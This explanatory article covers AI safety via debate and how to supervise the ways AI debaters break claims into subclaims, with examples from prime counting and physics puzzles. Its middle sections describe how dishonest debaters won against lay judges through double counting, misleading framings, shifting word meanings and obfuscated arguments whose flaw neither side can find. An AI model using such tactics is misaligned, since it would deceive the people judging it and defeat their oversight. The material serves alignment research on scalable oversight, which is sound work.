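# Supervising how AI debaters decompose questions into subclaims

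## How recursive debate depends on the decompositions debaters choose

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check themselves. Two AI debaters argue over an answer in front of a judge, and training rewards the winner. The judge is a person, or a model trained to judge as a person would. In recursive debate, a debater supports a claim by breaking it into smaller claims. The debaters then argue about one of these, then about one of its parts, and so on until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to decide.

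The smaller claims are called subclaims, and a decomposition is a set of subclaims with a rule for combining their answers. Debaters choose the decompositions, so a dishonest debater can choose a misleading one. Researchers have therefore considered supervising this choice, either by having people check decompositions during a debate or by training debaters on decompositions that people wrote or accepted. No published experiment appears to have trained recursive debaters on such decompositions. The case for this training rests on theory, experiments with people and trials of related training methods.

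### Why researchers proposed debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the idea in response to the limits of ordinary human feedback. For an easy task, a person can show the system what to do. For a harder one, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, the person cannot perform the task but can still tell a good attempt from a bad one. For still harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to see. A second system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might be wrong in an equally subtle way, and so might a reply to the criticism. In a debate, two systems continue this exchange until they reach something the person can judge.

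*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One debater, the author, writes a large change to a program, and the other, the reviewer, reviews it. The reviewer says that a certain function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The author defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer picks one step, a call to an outside library, and says that the library does not behave as the author claims. The author cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version. A person can then look up the version number and say who is right, without understanding the rest of the code.

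The judge sees only a small part of the argument. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments at OpenAI, explained in an interview with Filan (2021) why that part can be evidence about the whole. The full case for an answer is a tree of claims resting on further claims, and the opponent moves down this tree looking for a flaw. If a capable opponent could go anywhere in the tree and still ended at a sound claim, the rest of the tree is probably sound too. This inference depends on the opponent's ability, and Barnes said that a single transcript should not convince anyone who doubts that both sides played well.

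Recursive debate assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," as Irving and colleagues put it. They treated whether this holds in a given setting as an empirical question, and their own evidence was slight. In their one reported experiment, two programs argued over which digit an image showed, taking turns to reveal single pixels to a weak image classifier. The classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4 per cent on six random pixels to 88.9 per cent on six pixels chosen by the debaters. Neither program broke a claim into subclaims, so the result has little bearing on recursive debate.

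### A recursive debate step by step

The details differ between versions, but the core is as follows.

1. One debater makes a claim, for example an answer to the original question.
2. The same debater breaks the claim into subclaims and gives an answer to each.
3. An aggregation rule turns these answers into an answer to the claim. The rule might be "true if all are true" or "true if most are true"; for a count it might be addition.
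4. One disputed subclaim goes forward, and the debaters leave the others alone.
5. That subclaim becomes the claim of the next round, and the debater defending it breaks it up in turn.
6. After some number of rounds the debate reaches a leaf, a subclaim simple enough for the judge to decide directly.
7. The judge's verdict on the leaf settles the whole debate. The reward is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains the other loses.

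For the third step, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) assumes a simple rule that all parties accept before the debate begins. A debater whose answers do not yield the claim under that rule loses immediately. This prevents the most obvious kind of cheating, in which the answers plainly do not support the claim.

Versions differ most in the fourth step. In the 2018 proposal, the opponent points to the part that is a lie. Barnes explained to Filan that leaving this choice to the judge would be simpler but would not work. A layperson who hears two physicists accuse each other of a mistake can only guess which accusation to pursue, whereas the physicists know. She favoured letting a debater make the choice by giving up a small part of its score. An honest debater recovers those points on reaching the opponent's mistake, while a dishonest one keeps losing points looking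 for a mistake that does not exist. Li and colleagues have the opponent draw a subclaim at random, with carefully chosen odds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have the opponent assign a probability to each subclaim, and the debater who proposed the subclaims picks the one whose probability looks most wrong.

The game is meant to produce a training signal. Over many debates, the systems should learn that true answers win, and a trained system can then answer questions without debating. People need not judge every training debate, since a model can learn to predict their verdicts. Irving and colleagues expected this model to need less skill than the debaters, because judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one.

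### An example with prime numbers

There are eight prime numbers up to 20: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. Suppose a dishonest debater says there are nine, and the judge has time to test only a few of the twenty numbers. The following debate is adapted from one that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues used in *Writeup* to illustrate their rules.

The dishonest debater supports the total of nine with two subclaims, that there are five primes up to 10 and that there are four from 11 to 20. The aggregation rule is addition, and five plus four is nine. The split is valid because every number up to 20 falls into exactly one of the two ranges, so if the total is false, at least one of the counts must be false. The second count is right, since the primes from 11 to 20 are 11, 13, 17 and 19. The honest debater knows the first count is false and disputes it, because there are only four primes up to 10.

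The dishonest debater now has to defend the false count of five, and splits it again, claiming that there are three primes up to 5 and two more from 6 to 10. The first count is correct (2, 3 and 5), but the honest debater disputes the second and says there is only one. At this leaf, the judge tests only five numbers, 6 through 10, and finds that 7 is the only prime. The judge rules against the dishonest debater, who therefore also loses the debate about the nine.

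Putting the lie somewhere else would not have helped the dishonest debater. If they had said four up to 10 and five above, the debate would have gone into the upper range instead. When a total is false and the split is sound, at least one part must be false, so the opponent has one to pursue at every level. An honest debater who gives the total as eight is safe, because an opponent who challenges either half will only arrive at a true count.

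Irving and colleagues used the same halving method to show what debate might achieve. Each round halves the range, so a dispute about the primes up to 2ⁿ narrows to a single number after about *n* rounds. A range of a billion numbers takes about thirty rounds, and the judge only has to do some addition and subtraction and test one number at the end. More generally, they proved that with perfect play, a judge with modest computing power can get correct answers to any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, which Barnes, speaking to Filan, called totally unreasonable for real systems. The prime example doesn't depend on this assumption, because the honest debater can count primes. On harder subjects, the honest debater may be unable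 to tell which half contains the error.

### Factored cognition and amplification

Recursive debate belongs to a family of ideas called factored cognition. *Factored Cognition*, a primer from Ought, a research organisation that worked on the approach, describes it as breaking sophisticated learning and reasoning tasks into many small and mostly independent ones. Independence matters because whoever does one of the small tasks sees little of the rest. The judge in the prime debate, for example, looked at five numbers and needed nothing else. The approach is attractive because people can supervise small, explicit steps more easily than one long train of thought. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, gives a more specific form of this hope for debate, which it calls the factored cognition hypothesis. The hypothesis is that much of what a model knows has some argument behind it, perhaps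 an enormous one, whose every step a person could understand. Whether that is true of every question is in dispute.

Amplification is a related training method in which a person splits a hard question into subquestions, has a model answer them, and combines the answers. The model then trains on the original question and the combined answer, and can help with harder questions in the next round.

### What the reward leaves out

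Debate and amplification both work through a tree of questions. In amplification, a person or a model trained on that person's subquestions writes the questions, while in debate they come from a debater that is trying to win. Irving and colleagues also pointed out that amplification gives feedback on each step, while debate gives it on the game as a whole.

A debater therefore learns only from whether it won, so a careful decomposition and a slanted one get the same reward if both win. A sound decomposition is rewarded only indirectly, when an unsound one would have lost. For that to happen, the opponent has to notice the fault, and the rules have to allow an attack on it that the judge can follow. This is easy for a claim about the prime numbers in a range, since anyone can see that the two halves of a range make up the whole. A claim such as "this change to the program is safe" has no obvious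 list of parts, so the debater defending it chooses them.

The judge can't easily correct a bad decomposition at the end of a debate. Under the rules of Barnes and colleagues, the judge may read earlier rounds for context but should rule on the last one. If the debate went wrong three rounds earlier, even an accurate verdict on the final subclaim will not reveal it, and training will reinforce the mistake along with everything else the winner did.

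Irving and colleagues outlined a remedy in 2018 when they observed that training debaters on statements supplied by people would bring debate closer to amplification. Their paper also suggests a possible drawback. One apparent advantage of debate is that it can work where people can't find good enough subquestions, and a debater held to the decompositions people would write loses some of that advantage.

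### Three properties of a good decomposition

In the theory of debate, a good decomposition is valid, has subclaims the debaters can answer, and has low sensitivity. Brown-Cohen et al. and Li et al. analysed different sets of rules, and both proved that an honest debater who has such decompositions can win. In both proofs, human judgement supplies the correct answer at the leaf.

A decomposition is valid if its aggregation rule gives the right answer to the claim whenever the debaters answer every subclaim correctly. To count the primes up to 10, for example, debaters can validly split the numbers into those up to 5 and those above 5. A split into "up to 5" and "from 5 to 10" is invalid because it counts 5 twice, so the correct counts of three and two add up to five, although there are only four primes. In the illustrative debate from Barnes and colleagues, the dishonest debater tries to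 exploit this overlap by writing "between 5 and 10", and the honest debater asks what "between" means. If the range includes 5, the count of two is correct but the split is invalid. If it excludes 5, the split is valid but the count is wrong. The dishonest debater must choose one reading and loses either way, provided the rules let the honest debater challenge the split as well as the counts.

The second property is that the debaters can work out the correct answer to each subclaim. Barnes gave Filan an example where they cannot, in which a model relies on a rule of thumb because the rule worked throughout training. The model could defend the rule with two subclaims, that the rule worked on the first half of the training data and that it worked on the second half. This split is valid, but neither debater remembers the data well enough to tell whether either subclaim is true. Dishonest debaters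 can exploit this with obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither side can locate.

A decomposition has low sensitivity if a few wrong subclaims cannot change the answer to the claim. Li and colleagues give the example of a claim that most published papers on a question support a certain view, with one subclaim for each paper. If there are 99 papers and a debater counts 66 as supporting the view, at least 17 of those 66 subclaims must be wrong before the majority disappears. If the debater counts only 50, one wrong subclaim is enough.

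Counting primes is sensitive in this sense, since one wrong count changes the total. That did not matter in the debate about the nine, because the honest debater could see which count was wrong. When neither debater can see the error, the opponent has to pick subclaims more or less at random, and how well that works depends on sensitivity. A handful of random checks will probably find a false subclaim if 17 of 66 are false, but probably not if only one of 50 is.

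## How a misleading decomposition can win a debate

In 2019 and 2020, researchers at OpenAI tested debate with people playing the AI systems. The dishonest debaters kept finding ways to win, several of which depended on how they broke the question down. The researchers changed the rules each time and believed they had stopped most of the tricks. They found no rule that stopped arguments whose flaw neither debater could locate.

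### OpenAI's debates between people

A physicist paid according to how good their answers look to a layperson can do well with lazy or wrong answers that look right, and so can a model trained on a layperson's ratings. Barnes and colleagues looked for rules that would let laypeople get correct answers from human experts. They hoped to train models with the same rules, and thought that if no rules worked on people, training models with superhuman expertise would probably be hard too.

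The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need a good grasp of physics but little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same, because the floating cube displaces its own weight of water, and nearly all of that weight is ice that becomes water (the air weighs almost nothing). The researchers wanted puzzles that judges often got wrong and debaters understood well. They had trouble with one about slinky springs, because videos showed what the spring did but nobody on the team could find a convincing explanation of why.

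In each debate, one person honestly defended the correct answer, while the other defended a clearly worse one. The judge had at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. The team aimed for more than 90 per cent correct verdicts because it wanted honesty to have a clear advantage, not just a statistically detectable one.

Finding good judges was hard. The first ones came from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, where workers tend to rush. To get attentive laypeople, Barnes and Christiano later accepted only people who answered five out of five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. But even smart, motivated people who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably reach the right answer.

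One problem was that the early debates were free text, so a debater could avoid a question. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied from place to place. The dishonest debater pretended not to know what "varying" meant and added a new question. Judges found it hard to remember which objections a debater had ignored.

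The team responded with structured rounds. In each round, each debater supports their side with two to four claims, using at most 250 characters in total. Each can then object to the other's claims or to how they fit together. One disputed objection becomes the topic of the next round, which makes it harder to change the subject. A dishonest debater could still stall by repeatedly sending the debate back to the same question, but debaters give up points to choose the topic, which discourages this.

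This work was closer to stress-testing than to a controlled experiment. The researchers mostly debated among themselves and changed the rules as they went, and Barnes told Filan that even "experiments" was a slightly strong word for it. The work is good evidence that certain tricks exist, but it can't show how often they would succeed.

### True subclaims that do not add up

If a decomposition is invalid, all the subclaims can be true even though the original claim is false, so the opponent has no false subclaim to attack.

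In the simplest case, a dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10 by adding two true counts, that there are three primes from 2 to 5 and two from 5 to 10. The total is wrong only because 5 is counted in both ranges.

If the rules allowed the honest debater to dispute only the counts, the judge would check the disputed count, find it correct and rule for the dishonest debater. The false total of five could then support a false total of nine for the primes up to 20. A more careful judge or extra rounds would not help, because every count is correct.

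The honest debater must therefore be able to attack the split itself, and the rules of Barnes and colleagues allow this by permitting objections to the structure of an argument. Li and colleagues also require an aggregation rule that people can easily check, so they can see that correct answers to the subclaims will give a correct answer to the claim. In the prime example, a judge can easily see that 5 falls in both ranges without knowing which numbers are prime.

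Overlaps are harder to spot in ordinary language. A debater might argue that renovating an office will save four million a year, two million from lower energy use and two million from lower running costs. If the running costs are mostly energy bills, the debater has counted much of the saving twice. Both figures may be accurate, and a judge would have to know what each includes to notice the overlap.

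### A framing that leaves out what matters

Some decompositions contain no overlap and no false statements but still lead to the wrong answer because they leave out the fact that decides the question. Barnes and colleagues found that the dishonest debater would often break the problem down in the wrong way, then make claims that were "individually true" but led to the wrong answer within that breakdown.

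In the melting ice cube example, the water level stays the same. The ice displaces its own weight of water, so when it melts it exactly fills the space it took up below the waterline, with or without an air bubble. A dishonest debater could argue that the level falls by pointing out that part of the bubble sits below the waterline, where it takes up space, and that the air escapes when the ice melts. Both statements are true, and they seem to imply that the water will drop to fill the space, but they leave out the weight of the ice.

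Leaving things out can help a debater win on questions outside physics too. In a conversation with Filan, Barnes discussed the question of where to go on holiday, with subquestions about the climate, the price of flights and whether one's passport is ready. A debater could make a strong case for a destination by citing only its weather and cheap flights, without mentioning that the passport will not arrive in time.

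In a strict recursive debate, the honest debater has no good reply to this because they have to dispute one of the subclaims, and all of them are true. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a "meta-debate" to each round, a question asking which answer is better given all the questions and answers in that round. If the subclaims don't support the dishonest answer, the honest debater can choose this question and argue about the framing.

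The team also noticed that an honest debater did worse when they spent the whole debate attacking the other side's framing than when they made their own case. Under the revised rules, both debaters present an argument at the same time, and both can attack. The honest debater in the ice example could then open with the point about weight instead of having to fit it into a reply about bubbles.

Meta-debate works only if the honest debater can explain to a layperson why the framing is misleading. That is possible for the ice cube, since a debater can break down and defend the claim about weight. It may not be possible when the choice of framing rests on experience. Barnes gave Filan the example of two debaters who disagree about whether to approach a physics problem through energy or through forces. One has found over many problems that energy works better, and the other says the opposite. Neither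 has a logical argument for their preference, and checking either preference would mean going back through the earlier problems.

Framing can also matter when the verdict is correct. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) studied a mathematical model in which a debater reports a series of probabilities and the opponent can challenge any that look wrong. Small distortions in these reports barely affect who wins, but a debater can use them to pass on information about an unrelated matter, and the total amount can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The paper measures how much information a transcript contains and doesn't test whether it would influence human readers. Still, the result means a correct verdict doesn't prove that the debaters chose and framed their claims fairly.

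### A word that changes meaning between subclaims

Structured rounds made it easier for a dishonest debater to use a word in one sense in one subclaim and in another sense in the next. With 250 characters, debaters have little room to define their terms, and the judge rules on one small piece of the argument with most of the context missing.

This happened in a debate about an iceberg with air trapped inside it. The dishonest debater argued that the water would spill over once the air escaped, because the iceberg would then float lower and displace more water. The argument depends on what "the iceberg" refers to.

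| What "the iceberg" means | Does its displacement increase when the air escapes? | Would an increase make the water spill over? |
|---|---|---|
| The ice together with the air inside it | No | Yes |
| The ice alone | Yes | No |

Under either reading, one step of the argument fails, but the debater never has to choose a reading. If the opponent disputes that the displacement increases, the debater says they meant the ice alone. If the opponent disputes that the water would spill over, the debater says they meant the ice together with the air. To a judge who sees only one of these exchanges, both the claim and its defence seem reasonable.

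Barnes and colleagues listed further ambiguities in the same phrase. "Displacement" could mean the volume of ice below the waterline or the water that the weight of the ice pushes aside, and "weight" also had two possible meanings. Explaining the switch to the judge did not work reliably for honest debaters. The judge could not rule against everyone who was ambiguous, because the limited space made honest debaters ambiguous too.

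Cross-examination can stop a debater from changing what an earlier statement meant. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater at that moment. The opponent can later ask this copy what the statement meant and show the judge the answer. The copy has no record of which part of the argument is now under attack, so it can't choose the more convenient meaning.

In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would ask the copy whether "displacement" covers the air as well as the ice. If the copy usually answers that it covers only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If the copy usually includes the air, the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, since the air escapes and does not sink. If the copy's answers vary, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. The rules allow a moderate number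 of attempts, such as ten, and the debater may choose which answer to quote.

Barnes and Christiano report that cross-examination also helps in theory, extending what debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems with exponentially long proofs. Like the earlier result, this one assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

The method has several weaknesses in practice. Nobody can save a copy of a person, so in the OpenAI debates a debater who got an unexpected answer could go back to the earlier round and replay it, which relied on good faith. A debater might also avoid giving the copy's questioner any clear answer. Barnes and colleagues hoped the judge would hold such evasion against the debater, but thought some mix of evasion and inconsistency might still succeed. They also worried about training, because the rules reward a debater for being unpredictable to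 its opponent and consistent with its own earlier copies, although all of them are the same model. They thought the resulting game had no equilibrium, meaning no stable pair of strategies for training to settle on.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

Even with these rules, the team ran into arguments that the honest debater knew were wrong but could not refute. In one case, Barnes played both sides of a debate about water squirting out of two pipes. As the honest debater, she believed that without friction the two jets had to reach equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one jet would go farther. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but she could not say which step contained the mistake.

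In what Barnes and Christiano call an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but the argument is long, only a few of its steps are wrong, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

One example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Nobody has published the primes, and finding them is far beyond ordinary methods. Suppose the question is whether RSA-2048 has any factors other than 1 and itself. The honest debater says it does, citing a primality test, which can show that a number has such factors without finding them, and a proof that the test works.

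The dishonest debater says that there are no such factors, and offers two subclaims: that there is no prime factor below some large number X, and that there is none above it. This decomposition is valid, because any prime factor must be below or above X, and anyone can rule out X itself by division. The honest debater knows that at least one of the subclaims is false. But to say which with any confidence, they would need to know roughly where the factors are, and if they could keep doing this as the ranges got smaller, they would have factored the number.

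The honest debater can still guess, but guessing rarely works in a long argument. If an argument has 1,024 leaves and each round halves the number remaining, the debate reaches a single leaf after ten rounds. An honest debater who guesses every round has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching a false leaf if there is only one, and a 1 in 128 chance if there are eight. If the debate ends at a true leaf, the judge rules for the dishonest debater.

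The judge can't solve this by distrusting long arguments, because honest arguments are often long too. When an honest debater gives a long, correct argument, the dishonest one can reply that it must contain a mistake they can't locate. So whether the argument is honest or obfuscated, the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater says is probably sound and the other says probably contains a flaw. If the judge checks a single step, it is always correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the obfuscated one (1,023 times out of 1,024 in the example above). A judge who accepts every argument that survives the check will accept obfuscated ones, and a judge who rejects any argument that might contain a hidden flaw will reject honest ones.

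Barnes and Christiano looked for features that would identify obfuscated arguments, but two candidates also appeared in many honest ones. The first was a difference between the argument and the debater's real reasons for believing its conclusion. Honest debaters often reach their answer through intuitions that a layperson can't check, so they have to give the judge a different, longer argument. The second was that a single error could bring down the whole argument. When the researchers partly wrote out honest arguments about the physics puzzles, they had around 30 claims before they were halfway through. A judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident at the leaves to rule for the honest debater, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable.

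The earlier remedies don't help much here. Structured rounds let a debater pursue a flaw, but only if they know roughly where it is. Cross-examination exposes a debater who changes their story, but a debater with an obfuscated argument can give the same answers every time. Meta-debate looks more promising, since the honest debater could use it to argue that the whole argument is of a suspicious kind. When a reader suggested this under the post by Barnes and Christiano, the reply was that this was the obvious next step but the grounds for suspicion might be hard to defend. For example, an expert who has solved enough physics problems may feel that a certain approach will get messy but have no argument for this that a judge could follow.

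The RSA example is one of the easier cases, as Barnes and Christiano say. The honest debater could explain that checking a proof about a primality test is much easier than factoring a huge number. If an able opponent finds no mistake in the proof, that is good evidence that there is none, whereas failing to find the factors shows very little. The physics arguments worried the researchers more because the two sides looked much more alike.

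It is less clear how often this would happen in real debates. Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had studied, but Barnes told Filan that they had not "robustly experimentally shown" this. They had written several such arguments and judged by eye that they looked convincing, without systematically testing whether other experts could find the flaws. Brown-Cohen and colleagues take the evidence more seriously. They point out that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in the OpenAI work, and think debaters are likely to end up using it in some settings.

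A later experiment had much better results. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) held 154 debates between people about science fiction stories that the judges had not read. The judges chose the right answer 84 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent when they heard from only one expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The researchers described only 4 per cent of the debates that judges got wrong as hard for an attentive judge to follow. In 46 per cent, the honest debater had failed to make good use of the evidence.

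But obfuscation was less likely to succeed in these debates. Debaters could quote the story word for word, and the judge could rely on the quotations, so a single passage could settle a dispute that might have needed a long chain of reasoning in physics. The debates were also short, averaging 2.7 rounds, and did not narrow down to one subclaim. Michael and colleagues add that there may be stronger dishonest strategies that their debaters did not find. Their results show that debate can work well when the evidence is easy to quote, but not how well it works when the evidence is hard to quote.

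### Which failures a person could catch

A person who checks a decomposition before the debate continues sees the claim, all its subclaims and the aggregation rule together, while the judge rules on a single subclaim at the end. How much this advantage helps depends on what is wrong with the decomposition.

Double counting is the easiest flaw to catch. A checker can see that the ranges "2 to 5" and "5 to 10" overlap, even without knowing whether either count is right.

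A misleading framing is harder to catch, because the checker has to notice what the argument leaves out. Most people would think of the passport when they read an argument about a holiday, but fewer would see that an argument about a melting ice cube should mention its weight. OpenAI's judges were chosen partly for not knowing much physics.

Shifts in meaning fall somewhere in between. A checker sees "the iceberg" in both subclaims at once and, much as in cross-examination, can ask what it means before the debater knows which subclaim the opponent will attack. But the checker first has to notice that the phrase is ambiguous, and the researchers found more readings of it than they could explain in a short debate.

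A checker will rarely catch an obfuscated argument, since there may be nothing wrong with the decomposition. For example, splitting the possible factors of RSA-2048 into those below X and those above it is valid, and a careful person should accept it. But the debaters can't answer the resulting subclaims, and the checker can't see this from the wording because it depends on the debaters' abilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues try to solve this by changing the rules of the debate so that the opponent can win without finding the flaw.

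Amplification has the same problem, even though nobody in it is trying to mislead. In a comment on the post by Barnes and Christiano, Barnes wrote that the equivalent of an obfuscated argument in amplification is a decomposition with questions that the model doesn't know how to answer. The model may answer them anyway, and the person combining the answers can't always tell whether the decomposition was good without unpacking the entire tree. Having an honest person write the subquestions therefore doesn't prevent the problem, because the model can still get a sensible question wrong.

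## Checking a decomposition before the debate continues

The check happens after a debater breaks a claim into subclaims and before the debate moves on to one of them.

1. The debater gives the checker the claim, the subclaims and the aggregation rule.
2. The checker answers one question: if the debaters answered every subclaim correctly, would this rule give the right answer to the claim?
3. If the checker says yes, the debate continues with a disputed subclaim, whose own decomposition will need the same approval.
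4. If the checker says no, the debater loses. A milder version lets the debater propose another decomposition.

The checker only has to judge whether the claim would follow if the subclaims were true, so it doesn't have to know whether any of them is true. For example, the dishonest debater who said there were nine primes up to 20 should pass the check, because splitting the range at 10 is valid and the lie is in one of the counts.

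Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic*, asked nearly the same question about some 1,000 decompositions that two OpenAI models had written for quiz questions. One decomposition supported the claim that Ordos City is in western China with the premises that the city is mostly rural and that mostly rural areas of China are often in the west. The annotators gave it 2 out of 5 because both premises could be true of a city in the east. For one group of questions, the annotators ignored whether the premises were true, as a checker in a debate would. Some decompositions of wrong answers then passed, as the split behind the nine primes should.

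A checker also has to test the rule in both directions. Suppose the question is whether 35 is composite, meaning it has factors other than 1 and itself. A dishonest debater who wants the answer "no" offers a single subclaim, that 3 divides 35, and the rule "composite if the subclaim is true, otherwise not". The subclaim is false, so the rule gives the answer "no", which is wrong because 35 is 5 times 7. A checker who tests only the true case might accept the rule, because 35 would be composite if 3 divided it.

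*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat et al., 2026) calls the two directions sufficiency (the claim must be true if all the subclaims are) and necessity (all the subclaims must be true if the claim is). The subclaim about 3 is sufficient but not necessary. For the rule "true if all are true", a checker who doesn't know the answers should insist on both.

### The formal version

Li and colleagues build the check into the aggregation rule and call the result a one-step aggregator. Write *L*(*x*) for the correct answer to a claim *x*, either yes or no. A debater breaks *x* into a list of subclaims *y* and gives a list of answers *z*. The aggregator *M* takes all three and returns yes, no or a rejection. It has to satisfy two conditions:

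- Whether it rejects depends only on the claim and the subclaims, not on the debater's answers.
- If it accepts, then *M*(*x*, *y*, *z*) = *L*(*x*) whenever every answer in *z* is correct.

Under this definition, an aggregator must never accept an invalid decomposition, but it may reject a valid one that is hard to verify. An aggregator that rejected everything would meet the definition, so Li and colleagues add that a useful one should accept most of the decompositions that are obviously valid.

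False acceptance matters more than false rejection because the proof relies on the opponent being able to find a wrong answer to some subclaim whenever the answer to the claim is wrong. After a false acceptance, the answers to the subclaims may all be correct even though the answer to the claim is wrong.

False rejection hurts the honest debater, whose guaranteed win depends on a decomposition that the aggregator accepts at every level. A debater who proposes a rejected decomposition loses immediately. Li and colleagues reason that a clever debater would therefore never propose one, and they leave rejections out of the rest of the analysis. This is reasonable when the aggregator is a simple algorithm that both debaters know in advance, but when the checker is a person, even an honest debater has to guess what that person will accept.

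The theory also requires that the aggregator's property "can be easily verified by human judgment". But no simple algorithm can tell whether a list of possible faults in a program is complete, so somebody has to judge each list. The proofs don't allow for errors in these judgments. Supervising decompositions is meant to make the assumption true, or close enough for debate to work.

### Why resemblance to a human decomposition is a poor test

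A test that takes less human work would be to have people write a reference decomposition and have a computer score a debater's proposal by how closely it resembles the reference. Nobody would then have to judge each new proposal. But most claims have many valid decompositions, and an invalid one can closely resemble a valid one.

Suppose the reference decomposition for counting the primes up to 20 splits the range at 10. The table compares it with two other proposals, both of which add up their counts.

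| Proposed split | Correct counts | Total | Resembles the reference? | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10; 11 to 20 (the reference) | 4 + 4 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Up to 11; 11 to 20 | 5 + 4 | 9 | Almost identical | No |
| By last digit: 1; 3; 7; 9; any other digit | 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 2 | 8 | Hardly at all | Yes |

The split by last digit is valid because every number ends in exactly one digit. A similarity score would still rate the split that counts 11 twice higher, since that split differs from the reference by a single number. A debater trained on such a score would learn to imitate the usual wording and avoid good decompositions that nobody had thought of. The score also requires a reference, but debate is most attractive for questions that people don't know how to break down.

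Researchers have used comparisons of this kind, though usually as one measure among several. *DECOMPOSERL* (Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro, 2026) trains a model to check factual claims by asking questions about them. One of the seven rewards compares the number of questions with the number in a reference written by another model. If *r* is the first number divided by the second, the reward is 1 − |*r* − 1|, or zero if that is negative. On the prime example, the split that counts 11 twice would get a reward of 1, while the split by last digit would get zero because it has five parts and the reference has two. The reward did help in the paper's setting, where removing it lowered accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of claims by 1.7 percentage points.

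A looser comparison ignores the wording and number of subclaims. Roy Dipta and Ferraro (2025), in *If We May De-Presuppose*, found that a model's questions addressed 87 to 89 per cent of the subclaims in an existing set. This comparison would be fairer to decompositions with unfamiliar wording, but a split by last digit would still miss both of the reference's subclaims. A decomposition could also score highly while including an extra, misleading question.

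Having a checker judge whether the particular decomposition works avoids these problems, but it takes more effort, and people need to agree on what counts as good enough. Weir and colleagues found that earlier annotators, who had only general instructions, often disagreed. Their rubric had more than 30 conditions for scoring relevance, redundancy, factual accuracy and sufficiency, and raw agreement was 79 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for the best earlier dataset.

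### Criteria from automated claim verification

Such a rubric can draw on automated claim verification, which checks the accuracy of text, usually from a language model. A typical system splits the text into subclaims, looks up evidence for each and combines the verdicts. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) found that a widely used accuracy score depended on the decomposition method, so a model could get a poor score because the text was split badly.

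Two of the field's main criteria are entailment, meaning that each subclaim follows from the original text, and coverage, meaning that the subclaims together capture everything checkable in it. These correspond roughly to necessity and sufficiency. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, measured both for several methods. With VeriScore, one of these methods, 99 per cent of the subclaims followed from the text but they captured only 56 per cent of its checkable details, so a checker who tested only for entailment would have found almost nothing wrong.

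Coverage in this sense concerns only what the text mentions. That is enough for a sentence listing 50 stars and 13 stripes on a flag, but not for the claim that the water level falls when an ice cube with a bubble in it melts. That claim doesn't mention weight, so a decomposition can cover all of it and still leave out the fact that decides the question. Roy Dipta and colleagues use a measure closer to what a debate needs. They show a second model only the answers to the questions, have it guess the verdict on the claim, and compare the guess with the known verdict. This can reveal a missing fact, but only for claims whose verdict is already known, so it is more useful in training than in a live debate.

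Subclaims can also lose their intended meaning out of context. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence describing a man named Miller as the architect of a president's immigration policies. A careless system might extract the subclaim that Miller is an architect, then confirm it with evidence about a different Miller who designs buildings. To find such cases, they add as much context as possible to each subclaim, then search for evidence on both the original and the expanded version. They look for subclaims whose two versions get different verdicts, and for cases like Miller's, where both versions are supported but the evidence for the original doesn't support the expanded one. By this measure, about a fifth of the subclaims from each method they tested had a problem. A checker in a debate could similarly ask the debater to spell out every term, which should help with words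 such as "iceberg" that change meaning between subclaims.

Hidden presuppositions are harder to notice because the debater never states them as subclaims. Roy Dipta and Ferraro consider the claim that a Bollywood film won an Oscar in 1928. The question "Which Bollywood film won?" presupposes that there were Oscars that year, but the first ceremony was in 1929. Their system rewrites such questions so that each assumption becomes a separate question. Their full method, which splits claims into questions and then removes presuppositions, improved accuracy by roughly 2 to 5 points, but most of the gain came from the splitting. Removing presuppositions added at most about one point in the main results, and it lowered accuracy for two of the three prompts on a set of Wikipedia claims. This step may matter more in a debate, because a debater could hide a false assumption on purpose and the opponent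 would have no subclaim to dispute.

The effect of redundancy depends on the aggregation rule. If a claim is true only when all its subclaims are, repeating one wastes time but doesn't change the answer. Under a majority rule, repetition can reverse the answer. Suppose four of ten papers support a view, and a debater lists each of the four twice, once as a preprint and once as a journal article. Then eight of the fourteen entries, a majority, support the view.

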